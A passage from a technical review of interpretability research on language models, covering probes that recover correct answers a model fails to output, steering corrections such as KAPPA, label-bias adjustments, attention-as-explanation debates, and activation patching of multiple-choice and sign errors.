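| One key, three values | 256 | 35.4% | 33% |
| One key, three values | 512 | 12.4% | 33% |

All four results are well above 2%, so the hidden state contained some trace of the correct value. Only the first is clearly above the stricter baseline. Even in that case, the probe may have simply learned to pick the rarer of the two values, because the wrong value appears about a dozen times more often in the prompt than the right one.

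### Available and used information

Karim and colleagues describe an unused answer in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If *V* is the correct value, *H* the hidden state and *Y* the model's best candidate, they define

$$I_{\text{avail}}=I(V;H),\qquad I_{\text{used}}=I(V;Y)$$

The model computes *Y* from *H*, so the used information can't exceed the available information. An answer is present but unused when the available information is large and the used information is small.

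Neither quantity is easy to measure directly. For *M* equally likely candidates and an error rate ε, Fano's inequality gives a minimum for the used information:

$$I_{\text{used}}\ge \ln M-h(\varepsilon)-\varepsilon\ln(M-1)$$

Here *h*(ε) is the entropy, in nats, of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. In the 256-token probe experiment, the model's best candidate was right 25.5% of the time. With 50 candidates, that accuracy gives a minimum of 3.91 − 0.57 − 2.90, or about 0.45 nats. The probe's accuracy of 73.9% gives a minimum of 2.32 nats by the same formula.

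The contrast suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model used less information than it had. The figure for used information is only a minimum, so the true amount could be larger. For example, a model that always output the word after the correct one in a fixed list would have an accuracy of 0%, yet you could work out the correct value from every answer. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that the figure for the probe is also only a rough proxy, because it covers errors alone.

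### Restating the value near the question

To test whether distance caused the errors, the researchers repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens in the filler before the question. Each row of the table covers 400 prompts.

| Model | Task | Tokens of filler | Accuracy without restatement | Accuracy with restatement | Gold margin with restatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Two keys | 1,024 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 2.88 |
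| Qwen2.5-3B | One key, three values | 1,024 | 0.0% | 76.3% | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Two keys | 2,048 | 0.0% | 85.3% | 1.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | One key, three values | 2,048 | 0.0% | 0.3% | −1.35 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | One key, three values | 1,024 | 44.0% | 96.8% | 2.70 |

In the first row, correct answers rose from 0 to 399 out of 400, so Qwen can do the task when the value is close to the question. But this doesn't show that the original hidden state contained the value, because the restatement supplies it again. The researchers report no probe results at 1,024 tokens, so the recovery and the 73.9% probe result come from different conditions.

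They also designed two controls, one restating something irrelevant and one restating the wrong value, but report results only for correct restatements. So the repeated format could in principle account for some of the gain.

Restatement failed for Llama at 2,048 tokens in the one-key task. Karim and colleagues attribute this to the model no longer outputting candidates. The negative gold margin suggests a further problem, since on average the model still ranked a wrong candidate above the right one.

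A more natural task with notes and shuffled options gave mixed results in larger models. At 2,048 tokens, restating the relevant note raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 43% to 60% and Gemma-2-9b-it's from 82% to 100%. But with no restatement and no filler, Gemma scored only 33% and declined to answer about half the questions, so distance from the note evidently wasn't its main difficulty.

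Activation patching gave some indication of where the models lost the correct value. The researchers copied the output of one layer at a time from prompts with random filler into otherwise identical prompts where the repeated competitor caused an error. Copying the output of one late attention layer restored up to 18% of the margin between the correct value and its competitor in Qwen, 23% in Llama and 36% in Gemma. Copying the output of the last feed-forward layer lowered the margin in Qwen and Gemma and slightly raised it in Llama.

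Karim and colleagues' measurements don't clearly support their inference that late feed-forward networks corrupt the answer. If those networks had caused the errors, replacing their output with output from a successful run should have helped, but it made things worse in two of the three models.

### The gap on multiple-choice questions

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) looks for correct answers that a model encodes but doesn't choose on standard tests. The study trained two probes on the same hidden state, taken just before the model outputs its answer. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose. To limit the effect of the model's preference for certain option letters, the study tried 32 prompt formats and kept the one that spread the model's answers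 most evenly over the options.

The prediction probes were often more than 90% accurate, so the hidden state clearly indicates which answer the model will choose. The knowledge probes were less accurate, but they did better than the model's own answers in 18 of 22 comparisons, tied in two and did worse in two. The comparisons covered 11 datasets and two models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

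The gap varied greatly by benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, PubMedQA and the science and social science parts of MMLU, the probe and the model were within 0.6 points of each other. The largest gaps were on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes. On TruthfulQA, the probe was 19.6 points ahead of Llama and 21.3 ahead of Qwen. On BBQ's questions about age, it was 29.3 points ahead of Llama.

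Park and colleagues also measure the gap by how often the probe and the model disagree, which can exaggerate how much knowledge goes unused. On a four-option version of GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, the probe disagreed with Llama on 46% of questions. But the probe was right on only 36.6% of them, and Llama on 32.6%, so most of these disagreements don't show that Llama ignored a correct answer.

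Qwen may also make errors on GSM8k because it hasn't worked out the solution by the time it answers. When it had to choose an option immediately, it got 47.8% right, and a linear probe on its hidden state just before the answer got 50.3%. Qwen got 91.6% right when it could write a free-form answer, so it could evidently solve most of the problems.

### A geometric account and a correction

Each probe has one set of weights per option. Multiplying these weights by the hidden state *h* gives one number per option, which Park and colleagues treat as a coordinate. The knowledge coordinates are $W_{know}^\top h$ and the prediction coordinates are $W_{pred}^\top h$, leaving out constants, where $W_{know}$ and $W_{pred}$ are the probes' weight matrices.

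If the model always chose the option its hidden state marks as correct, the two sets of coordinates should be strongly correlated. Park and colleagues reported in a presentation that the correlation in Qwen was 0.97–0.99 on two datasets with a small gap, but only 0.61–0.68 on two with a large gap.

The researchers also measured the angle between the spaces that the two sets of weights span. It averaged 60–80° in middle layers and nearly 90° in late ones, about the same as for random directions. Across eight datasets, the probe and model tended to disagree more when the angle was larger. The rank correlation was 0.976 for Llama and 0.619 for Qwen, but the Qwen correlation wasn't significant.

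Two probes at right angles can still read the same information. For example, if every hidden state has the form (*x*, *x*), probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles but always give the same reading. The correlations are therefore more informative about the gap than the angles alone.

Park and colleagues' correction, KAPPA, changes the hidden state while the model runs so that its prediction coordinates follow its knowledge coordinates. It makes the smallest change that achieves this:

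$$h'=h+W_{pred}\,(W_{pred}^\top W_{pred})^{-1}\big(\alpha\,W_{know}^\top h-W_{pred}^\top h\big)$$

Suppose a hidden state is (0.4, −0.6), where the first number is C's lead over B on the prediction probe and the second is C's lead over B on the knowledge probe. The model is about to choose C, although the knowledge probe favours B. With α = 1, KAPPA changes the state to (−0.6, −0.6), so the two numbers match and the prediction moves to B. The experiments used α = 30 for a change at one layer and α = 10 for changes at several layers, so the corrections were much larger than matching the numbers would require.

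The table shows the accuracy of each model, of the same model with KAPPA at three layers, and of the knowledge probe. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Dataset | Llama | Llama with KAPPA | Llama probe | Qwen | Qwen with KAPPA | Qwen probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 32.6% | 34.6% | 36.6% | 47.8% | 49.1% | 50.3% |
| BBH, algorithmic | 45.1% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 51.0% | 52.2% | 55.4% |
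| BBH, language | 59.6% | 63.0% | 63.5% | 61.1% | 62.8% | 66.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 65.6% | 76.3% | 58.8% | 61.9% | 80.1% |
| BBQ, age | 59.9% | 72.3% | 89.1% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 92.5% |
| BBQ, religion | 67.6% | 76.5% | 78.1% | 79.6% | 80.2% | 80.3% |

KAPPA raised accuracy in every case, by 0.6 to 12.4 points. Applying it to six layers worked better on some datasets and raised Llama to 73.5% on TruthfulQA, but it gave only 68.8% on BBQ's questions about religion. The gap between the model's accuracy and its probe's also appeared in larger models. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 14B scored 71.6% and its probe scored 85.8%. Applying KAPPA to six layers raised the model's score to 77.7%.

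KAPPA helped little when Qwen2.5 7B wrote its own answers instead of choosing from options. Applied at one layer, with probes trained on the multiple-choice version, it raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.7% to 44.2% but lowered it on GSM8k from 91.6% to 90.7%.

### Answers hidden by a preference for one label

A strong preference for one label can also hide a correct answer, and a much simpler correction can then recover it. In the logic test by Yan and colleagues, the string scores of Qwen3.5-9B selected "unknown" almost every time. The researchers added a constant to the score of each label:

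$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\,(s_y+c_y)$$

They chose the constants so that the model's answers on a separate set of questions would split evenly among the three labels. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it assumes that the labels are equally common, which was true of their tests.

On one question whose correct answer was "true", the raw scores were −5.89 for "true", −6.18 for "false" and −3.49 for "unknown". The wrong answer "unknown" therefore led "true" by 2.40, or odds of about 11 to 1. Adding the constants (3.25 for "true", 1.55 for "false" and 0 for "unknown") changed the scores to −2.64, −4.63 and −3.49, which made "true" the highest.

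The next table gives results on held-out questions. ProofWriter and FOLIO test logical deduction in ordinary language, and ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one text follows from another.

| Dataset | Model | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial logic, reworded | Qwen3.5-2B | 33.3% | 38.1% |
| Artificial logic, reworded | Qwen3.5-4B | 33.3% | 57.0% |
| Artificial logic, reworded | Qwen3.5-9B | 33.3% | 60.2% |
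| ProofWriter | Qwen3.5-4B | 33.3% | 65.3% |
| ProofWriter | Qwen3.5-9B | 33.4% | 67.8% |
| ProofWriter | OLMo-2-1B | 36.2% | 56.6% |
| ProofWriter | Llama-3.1-8B | 33.3% | 47.7% |
| ProofWriter | Pythia-12B | 34.3% | 33.5% |
| ANLI | Qwen3.5-4B | 47.8% | 57.1% |
| FOLIO | Qwen3.5-4B | 33.5% | 56.5% |
| FOLIO | Qwen3.5-9B | 34.8% | 63.8% |

The correction had no reliable effect on Pythia-12B, and it left Qwen3.5-9B at 63.8% on ANLI because that model's scores hadn't collapsed onto one label there. Where scores had collapsed, the correction needed very little data. On the reworded logic test, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 58.0% with constants fitted on 25 questions, compared with 60.2% with constants fitted on 1,000.

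Even after correction, the string scores remained well below the 83.0% that a probe reached on the same reworded questions. A constant per label can remove a general preference, but not distortions that vary from question to question. Some of the difference may also come from what the probe learned in training.

### Could the probe have learned the task?

A probe trained on correct answers may learn to compute them from other information in the hidden state. If a hidden state contains the numbers 347 and 512 in a suitable form, a linear probe can learn to add them, even if the model never does. High probe accuracy would then reflect the probe's training rather than an answer the model had computed but failed to use.

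In about half of BBQ's questions, for example, the text doesn't give enough information to answer, so the correct option is "undetermined". Llama chose this option in only 13–27% of cases, while the knowledge probes chose it in 38–51%. The probes could have learned from the training labels how often "undetermined" is right. KAPPA's benefits don't rule this out, because KAPPA steers the model towards whatever the probe predicts and would raise accuracy just as well if the probe had learned the task from the labels.

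One way to check is to test a probe on a different kind of question. Park and colleagues found that most of their probes transferred poorly between datasets. However, probes trained on TruthfulQA raised agreement on BBQ's age questions by 5.7 points, even though the two datasets differ in their option labels and number of options. Poor transfer suggests that the probes learned something specific to each dataset, but a model might also represent correctness differently for different kinds of questions.

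A probe trained on less data has less opportunity to learn the task. KAPPA still improved on the unmodified models when Park and colleagues trained its probes on 10% of the data. In Yan and colleagues' artificial logic test, a probe on Qwen3.5-9B reached 73.2% accuracy after 100 labelled questions and 92.9% after 2,000, so much of the relevant information is easy to extract, but the probe's accuracy still depends substantially on training.

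Yan and colleagues also trained probes on random labels, and these scored 30.4–34.1%, close to chance. This control is limited because, if each question has its own random label, no method can predict the labels of new questions better than chance, however much it can learn. The result makes an error in the testing procedure less likely, but it doesn't show that the probe trained on real labels merely read an existing answer.

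A classifier that sees only the words of the prompt is a more informative baseline. Trained on the same kind of questions, it reached 64.0% on Yan and colleagues' logic test and 38.1% when they reworded the questions. The probe on Qwen3.5-9B reached 97.2% and 83.0%. The probe's success therefore depended on something the model had computed, though that could have been an intermediate result rather than the answer.

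The added constants are the best evidence that a model's scores contain answers the model does not use. Three labels need only two adjustable numbers, which the researchers set without seeing any correct answers, so the correction could not learn logic. To check that the gain did not come only from balancing the label counts, they compared the corrected answers with the same answers shuffled among the questions. On 576 ProofWriter questions that a word-based classifier had got wrong, Qwen3.5-9B's corrected answers were 65.1% accurate, 30.5 percentage points above the shuffled ones.

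The QK-score's gains over some models' own answers are open to a milder version of the objection, because the method uses labelled questions to select the head but not to train its weights. Karim and colleagues report no comparable control for their probes, so the objection remains largely unanswered there.

Pythia-12B shows why a probe's result needs this kind of support. A probe trained on 2,000 ProofWriter questions reached 65.2% accuracy, but adding constants to the model's scores did not improve the model's own accuracy. Either the information in the hidden state never reached the scores in usable form, or the probe did part of the reasoning itself.

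### Wrong answers with high certainty

A model can also give a wrong answer with high certainty to a question it has answered correctly before. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) studied such errors in Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The models had to answer trivia and web-search questions without documents or answer choices.

The researchers kept the questions that a model answered correctly and consistently over several attempts. They then asked these questions again with text added to the prompt. In one version, the added text sounds like a child asking for help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a hard test that they only need to pass. The researchers counted any wrong answer to these new prompts as an error made despite knowledge.

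They measured certainty in three ways, including the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely first tokens. In the Australia example, this difference would be 0.56 − 0.38, or 0.18. An answer counted as certain if its measured certainty exceeded the threshold that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

Between 10% and 40% of the errors under the altered prompts exceeded the certainty threshold, depending on the model, dataset and measure. These are shares of errors, not of all answers. If a model made 1,000 such errors on 20,000 questions it could otherwise answer, the errors above the threshold would be 0.5–2% of its answers to those questions.

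Errors above the threshold aren't by themselves evidence of a special kind of failure. In the bell-curve example with a mean gold margin of 1, the same rule would set the threshold at a margin of about 0.83, and 21% of wrong answers would exceed it. Selection of close calls alone would therefore produce a similar share.

With the child's prompt, the instruction-tuned Mistral model gave the first token a probability of 0.9 or more in about 20% of its errors. The runner-up can then have at most 0.1, so the gap between the top two logits is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. In the base Mistral model, the cutoff for the most certain 20% of errors was only 0.5. The larger Gemma-2-27B was about as certain of its errors as Gemma-2-9B, or slightly more so.

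Simhi and colleagues also tested whether the same questions produced high-certainty errors under both prompts. They divided the number of questions with such errors under both prompts by the number with such errors under at least one, a measure called Jaccard similarity. If each prompt produced 100 high-certainty errors and 40 questions were shared, the similarity would be 40/160, or 25%. When they measured certainty by the difference between the top two probabilities, they found similarities of 16–35%, compared with 2–13% for random selections of errors. High-certainty errors therefore tend to recur on the same questions, as they would if those questions had a strongly negative gold margin under both prompts.

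The Alice-and-Bob prompt may also encourage wrong answers, because it describes Alice as the smarter student and has Bob answer the questions. A model could therefore be imitating a mediocre student. The child's prompt contains no such suggestion, but certain errors occurred with that prompt too.

Simhi and colleagues established what a model knew from its answers to other prompts and didn't probe its hidden states during the errors. So their results don't show whether the correct answer could still be read from those states when the model gave a wrong one with high certainty. In Karim and colleagues' two-key task with 512 tokens of filler, the average gold margin was about −7, yet a probe identified the correct value on 39% of wrong-candidate errors. The hidden state may therefore contain information about the right answer even when the model favors a wrong one by a wide margin.

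## Do the signals drive the choice or only accompany it?

A signal can predict a model's answer without helping to produce it. For example, a probe might decode "Sydney" from a hidden state that no later layer uses. To test whether a signal helps produce the answer, researchers change part of the model's computation and check whether the answer changes. They can remove that part (ablation), replace it with the same part from another run (activation patching), or shift it in a chosen direction (steering).

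### How the interventions work

In the Australia example, C leads B by 0.4 logits. Suppose one attention head at the colon attends mostly to the "Sydney" option and adds 0.6 to C's lead. In zero-ablation, a researcher runs the prompt again with that head's output set to zero. If nothing else changes, B leads by 0.2 and the model outputs B. The head's output was therefore necessary for the model to answer C on this prompt.

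The head may have contributed even if the model still outputs C without it. A later layer may compensate for the missing output by adding 0.5 to C's lead, which leaves C ahead by 0.3. Researchers call this self-repair. Several components may also do the same job, so removing any one of them has little effect even though removing them all has a large one.

Zeroing can also do damage that has nothing to do with the answer. Suppose the head's output is (5, 0.2) on this prompt and averages (5, 0) over many prompts. Only the 0.2 is specific to the question, but zeroing also removes the 5, which later layers may rely on. Mean-ablation avoids this by replacing the output with its average. A narrower method removes only the part of a vector *h* that lies along one direction *d* of length 1:

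$$h'=h-(h\cdot d)\,d$$

With any of these methods, researchers need to remove random components of the same size for comparison, because damage anywhere in a network can change a close decision.

Activation patching needs a second prompt with a different answer. Suppose a researcher swaps the texts of options B and C in the Australia question, making B Sydney and C Canberra, and the model still chooses Sydney, now answering B. The researcher then runs the original prompt but replaces the hidden state at the colon in layer 20 with the one from the swapped prompt. If the output changes from C to B, the copied state contained the choice of a letter or list position. If the output stays at C, the state may have contained the choice of Sydney as content, or the choice may not have reached the colon yet.

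In the original prompt, B is Canberra, so a successful patch makes the model answer correctly even though the copied choice was Sydney. Patching can therefore show where a choice is stored without showing that the model can identify the right answer. Copying the final token's state after the last layer always transfers the answer, because the logits depend only on that state, so the informative result is the earliest layer at which copying works.

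Steering adds a vector *v* to the hidden state, multiplied by a chosen strength α:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

If each unit of *v* raises B's logit relative to C's by 0.2, a strength of 3 adds 0.6, and B leads by 0.2. This shows that the direction can control the answer, but not that the model uses it without steering. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change some answers, so researchers compare the result with random vectors of the same length. They also need to steer the model on questions it already answers correctly, because a vector that only favors B over C would fix the Australia question but cause errors on questions where C is right.

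### The dispute over attention as explanation

The debate over whether attention explains a model's output is older than today's chatbots. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested models based on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and update a state after each word. An attention layer then combined these states into one vector, which the model used to make its decision.

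The researchers reasoned that if attention explained the decision, its weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the output. They found no consistent agreement with the other measures. They also shuffled the weights and searched for adversarial ones, which were as different as possible from the originals but left the output nearly unchanged. They found many such alternatives.

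*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reproduces an example in which John and Sandra both travel to the garden and the question asks where John is. When the attention moved to a word irrelevant to the question, the output hardly changed. Both sentences mention the garden, so attention to the wrong sentence could still have led to the right answer.

Attention weights matter little if the vectors they average are alike. With the vectors (10, 1) and (10, 0.9), weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give (10, 0.99), and swapping the weights gives (10, 0.91). *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) cites a 2020 study that found the hidden states of LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, were so similar that the attention weights meant little.

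Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), they found that the adversarial weights performed less reliably than the learned ones, so the existence of alternatives didn't prove that attention was useless as an explanation. They also fixed all the weights at the same value, which worked about as well as learned attention on some datasets, according to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022). Those datasets are a poor test of whether attention explains a model's decisions, because the model doesn't need learned attention for them.

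The same survey describes an experiment by Serrano and Smith (2019), who set the highest attention weight to zero and found that the prediction often stayed the same. Words with the highest weights still tended to influence the output more than words with the lowest. Attention weights were therefore related to the importance of words, but too loosely to identify which words determined the output.

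These results don't transfer directly to current language models, which have many layers and hundreds or thousands of heads. Jain and Wallace limited their conclusion to models based on recurrent networks. In a transformer, researchers often intervene on a head's output instead of its attention weights. This tests whether the answer depends on what the head copies, but not whether the attention pattern alone explains the answer.

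### Where the model settles on a letter

For multiple-choice questions, attention carries the choice at an identifiable point. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) studied instruction-tuned versions of Olmo 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, along with Qwen2.5 1.5B, on MMLU, HellaSwag and an easy task with questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" The easy task requires almost no knowledge, so it mainly tests whether a model can match an answer to its letter.

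The researchers made two versions of each question, with the correct answer at A in one and at B in the other, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly in both. They then copied the hidden state of the final token from one version into the other, one layer at a time. In Olmo, copying the state on the colour task changed the predicted letter at layer 24 but not at any earlier layer. On HellaSwag, copying again had its main effect at layer 24, with small effects at layers 22 and 23.

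The researchers also used vocabulary projection, another name for the logit lens, to see when the letter's logit rose. It rose most at layers 26 and 29, after layer 24, which patching had identified. The lens alone would therefore have placed the choice too late, but it did reveal the later layers, missed by patching, that turn the choice into a high score for one letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that this conversion takes a couple of layers.

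They then examined the attention heads and feed-forward networks separately. On HellaSwag, a single attention head accounted for the patching effect at layer 24. The feed-forward networks raised the logits of all four letters about equally, while attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 widened the gap between the chosen letter and the others. In each layer, at most four of the 32 heads had a noticeable direct effect on any letter.

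Unusual labels delayed the choice. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the new letters at layer 29. In patching tests, states from these prompts also reliably produced the new letter only from layer 29 onwards. A researcher who read the logits of Q, Z, R and X at layer 26 could find a flat signal even though the model later answered correctly.

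The experiment patched only questions the model answered correctly, so it shows which layers produce the choice when the model is right, but not whether the same layers produce wrong answers. It does show that a small margin can have a cause other than trouble matching answers to letters. After full training, Olmo's base model matched colours to letters almost perfectly, but its margins stayed small on harder datasets even when it was right.

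The ablations of select-and-copy heads described earlier also support a causal role for attention in choosing a letter. So do the patching experiments by Wong and colleagues, where the effect became strong only just before the answer.

### Heads that cause a preference for certain labels

The attention heads that move information about letters can also introduce bias. Yang, Jian and Li (2025), in *Option Symbol Matters*, measured how accuracy changes when only the options' labels change. On RACE-Middle, a reading test, Mistral-7B answered 80.4% of questions correctly with the labels A to D, but only 54.5% with the Roman numerals i to iv.

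To find the heads responsible in Llama 2 7B, they used path patching. They ran each question with one set of labels (the reference run) and with another (the changed run). Then they repeated the reference run with one head's output taken from the changed run, while keeping the other heads at their reference values. They defined the head's effect as

$$e=\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell_{\text{reference}}}{\ell_{\text{reference}}-\ell_{\text{changed}}}$$

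where ℓ is the logit in each run. If the logit is 5.0 in the reference run, 3.0 in the changed run and 4.9 after patching, the effect is −0.1/2.0, or −5%. The researchers counted heads with effects stronger than −4% as important. There were only a few, almost all between layers 15 and 25.

The two heads with the strongest effects attended mainly to the option labels just before the model answered, and one of them attended most to the label the model then predicted. Two heads with weaker effects spread their attention over the text of the question and options. The strongest heads were good indicators of the choice, but the labels they attended to were also a source of bias.

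Yang and colleagues tested the 32 heads with the strongest effects in several ways. The table gives the average accuracy over three question sets and four kinds of label, then the difference in accuracy between the best and worst kinds of label on each set. The averages and differences are recalculated from their results.

| Change to the 32 heads | Average accuracy | MMLU gap (points) | RACE-Middle gap | RACE-High gap |
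|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 13.6 | 23.5 | 14.0 |
| Zero-ablation | 37.8% | 6.3 | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| Mean-ablation | 36.0% | 9.7 | 15.3 | 11.0 |
| Steering | 39.8% | 3.7 | 11.9 | 10.2 |

The steering method pushes each head's output further from that head's average, and pushes harder on heads with stronger effects. The average presumably reflects the head's usual bias, so this should make the output more specific to the question.

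Removing the heads narrowed the gaps, which supports the claim that the heads contribute to the bias. But most of the improvement came from Roman numerals, on which the model had done worst. Average accuracy with the other three kinds of label fell from 40.0% to 39.3% under zero-ablation. Llama 2 7B was not far above guessing on MMLU, so it had little accuracy to lose. The main comparison doesn't include random heads. Sizeable gaps remained after every intervention, so other components must contribute too.

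Feed-forward networks can cause similar biases. Wiegreffe and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Li and Gao, which found that GPT-2 models tended to answer A when given no worked examples. Changing a single vector in a feed-forward network substantially reduced this tendency.

### Attention to the right evidence with no effect on the answer

Attention can favour relevant text even when the mechanism meant to direct it there has no effect. In *Concept-Grounded Attention*, Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades (2026) tried to improve a model's answers by adding a term to its attention scores. The term favoured pairs of words whose concepts were connected in a graph built from the source documents. They tested it on flan-t5-small, a model with only 77 million parameters, using 200 questions that required facts from several passages.

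The researchers called concepts from the supporting facts "gold" and the others "distractors", so both terms refer to evidence, not answer options. Pairs of gold concepts received an average of 2.758 times as much attention as the other pairs with the new mechanism on and 2.759 times as much with it off, and all 200 answers were the same. The higher attention to gold pairs was therefore not evidence that the mechanism worked. The original model already attended more to the relevant evidence, partly because the gold concepts were close together in the text. When the researchers excluded pairs within the same concept and compared pairs at similar distances, the ratio fell to 2.03.

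The added term was too small to have much effect. It averaged 0.002, while the attention scores had a standard deviation of 4.30. Adding 0.002 to a score raises its weight relative to the others by 0.2%. The largest change in the output logits was typically 0.006, while the smallest margin between the top two tokens of an answer was typically 0.93.

The researchers then multiplied the term by increasingly large factors. In the table, F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer.

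| Strength of the mechanism | Average term | Gold-to-distractor ratio | Answers changed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 | 2.759 | – | 0.188 |
| As trained | 0.002 | 2.758 | 0 | 0.188 |
| 100 times | 0.196 | 2.648 | 9 | 0.190 |
| 1,000 times | 1.957 | 2.257 | 122 | 0.157 |
| 10,000 times | 19.57 | 2.445 | 136 | 0.111 |

Strong changes to the attention scores altered more than half of the answers, so attention affects this model's output. But the changes made the answers worse and never raised the gold-to-distractor ratio, so this particular mechanism failed.

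It also shows that attention to the right evidence can be a poor sign of a correct answer. The ratio was above 1 for all 197 questions on which the researchers could calculate it, yet only 13% of the model's answers matched the reference exactly. Exact matching rejects some answers with the right meaning, but even so, the model evidently attended to the right concepts on many questions it got wrong.

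### Errors that a probe detects but interventions don't fix

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal sign of an error can help to correct the error. They had models solve mathematics problems step by step and trained a linear probe to predict from the hidden states whether the final answer would be wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the first step of the solution reached an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier given only the words of that step. When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the model still gave wrong solutions an average of 4.55, compared with 4.87 for right ones.

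The difference between 0.787 and 0.590 is less certain than it looks. The paper gives the sample size as both 89 and 200 solutions, and the probe's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.634 to 0.840. The paper also reports the AUROC for the whole solution as both 0.800 and 0.953. The text classifier used only word frequencies, so it couldn't follow a calculation. A more capable method might find errors in the text that this classifier missed.

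To test whether the signal affects the solution, the researchers treated the probe's weights as an "error direction" *w* of length 1 and changed the hidden states while the model wrote:

$$h'=h-\alpha(h\cdot w)\,w$$

Setting α = 1 gives the directional ablation described above. Setting α = 2 reverses the component, and setting α = 8 reverses it and makes it seven times as large.

| α | Qwen2.5-3B accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy |
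|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 60% |
| 1 | 55% | 61% |
| 2 | 55% | 62% |
| 5 | 56% | 60% |
| 8 | 47% | 64% |

Removing the component barely changed accuracy, so neither model seems to need it to solve the problems, and it doesn't cause their failures. The direction that best separates right solutions from wrong ones may also differ from any direction that later layers use. If so, changing the probe's direction would not affect the cause of the errors.

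The researchers also took problems that a model solved on some attempts but not others, and copied hidden states from a correct solution into a new one. Replacing the states lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 35% and left the 7B model at 33%. An equal mixture of the two solutions' states lowered accuracy to 0% and 7%, respectively. Two solutions to one problem can have different text at the same position, so a copied state may not fit the words around it. When copied states make the output incoherent, the result can't show whether the error signal was a cause.

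Yuan and colleagues conclude that every intervention failed and that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". But in the same experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. All six accuracies for the 7B model, including the unpatched 33%, match fractions of 15, so the sample may have been as small as 15 problems and the gain only two more correct answers. That is too few to establish an effect, but it isn't a clear failure either.

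Two other experiments used the signal without changing the hidden states. In the first, the 3B model generated 12 solutions per problem, and picking the one with the lowest error score from the probe gave 62% accuracy. Picking the most common answer gave 75%. In the second, asking the model to revise its solution lowered accuracy by three points, and even limiting revision to solutions known to be wrong raised it by only one point.

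### Removing and reversing a wrong sign

The clearest tests on larger models concern a single wrong plus or minus sign. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) studied five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts. In one solution, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus instead of a plus, did everything else correctly, and answered 323 instead of 83.

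The candidates are the two signs, and the margin is the logit of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the other sign. The researchers fed each model its own solution up to the sign, changed something inside the model at that point, and measured the margin again. They used one set of solutions to choose which components to test and another to confirm the results.

Head 44 in layer 77 made the largest direct contribution to the wrong sign of any attention head in Qwen. On 147 new determinant errors, the wrong sign led by an average of 5.19 logits. Removing the head reduced the lead by only 0.17 logits and didn't change any of the signs. Removing all the attention in that layer didn't change any signs either.

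The researchers then removed the part along a "sign direction" that separates minus from plus from the output of each feed-forward network in a few late layers. The table shows the average change in the wrong sign's lead for determinant errors, and how many signs changed when they altered the selected layers together. The last column shows the average number of changes for random sets of five layers.

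| Model | Errors | Strongest head | Strongest single layer | Selected layers together | Signs changed | Signs changed, random layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 126 | −0.16 | −0.52 | −1.24 | 22 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 192 | −0.03 | −1.79 | −4.25 | 41 | 11.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 142 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.32 | 11 | 4.0 |
| Phi-4-14B | 150 | −0.46 | −0.21 | −0.19 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 147 | −0.17 | −0.46 | −2.52 | 24 | 2.1 |

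In Qwen, changing the selected layers together reduced the wrong sign's lead about 15 times as much as removing the head. The effect is evidently spread across the layers, so testing them one at a time would have made each look unimportant. But the layers account for only part of the lead, because after the change the wrong sign was still ahead by about 2.7 on average and remained in place in 123 of the 147 cases.

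A component's direct contribution to the logits did not reliably indicate its causal role. One head in Phi contributed 2.89 to the wrong sign on determinants, more than any feed-forward layer in that model. Removing it reduced the lead by only 0.46 on the 61 errors first used to select components, and the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test. In Gemma, two heads contributed almost nothing directly, but removing them changed the lead by about half a logit on integration problems, presumably because later layers used their output.

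Attention thus mattered much less here than in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*. A model answering a multiple-choice question has to bring information from the options to the final token, whereas these errors arose largely from biases in late layers. In Qwen, feed-forward networks in layers 75 and 78 pushed towards a minus even when the model correctly wrote a plus. This resembles a bias towards one answer letter in multiple-choice questions.

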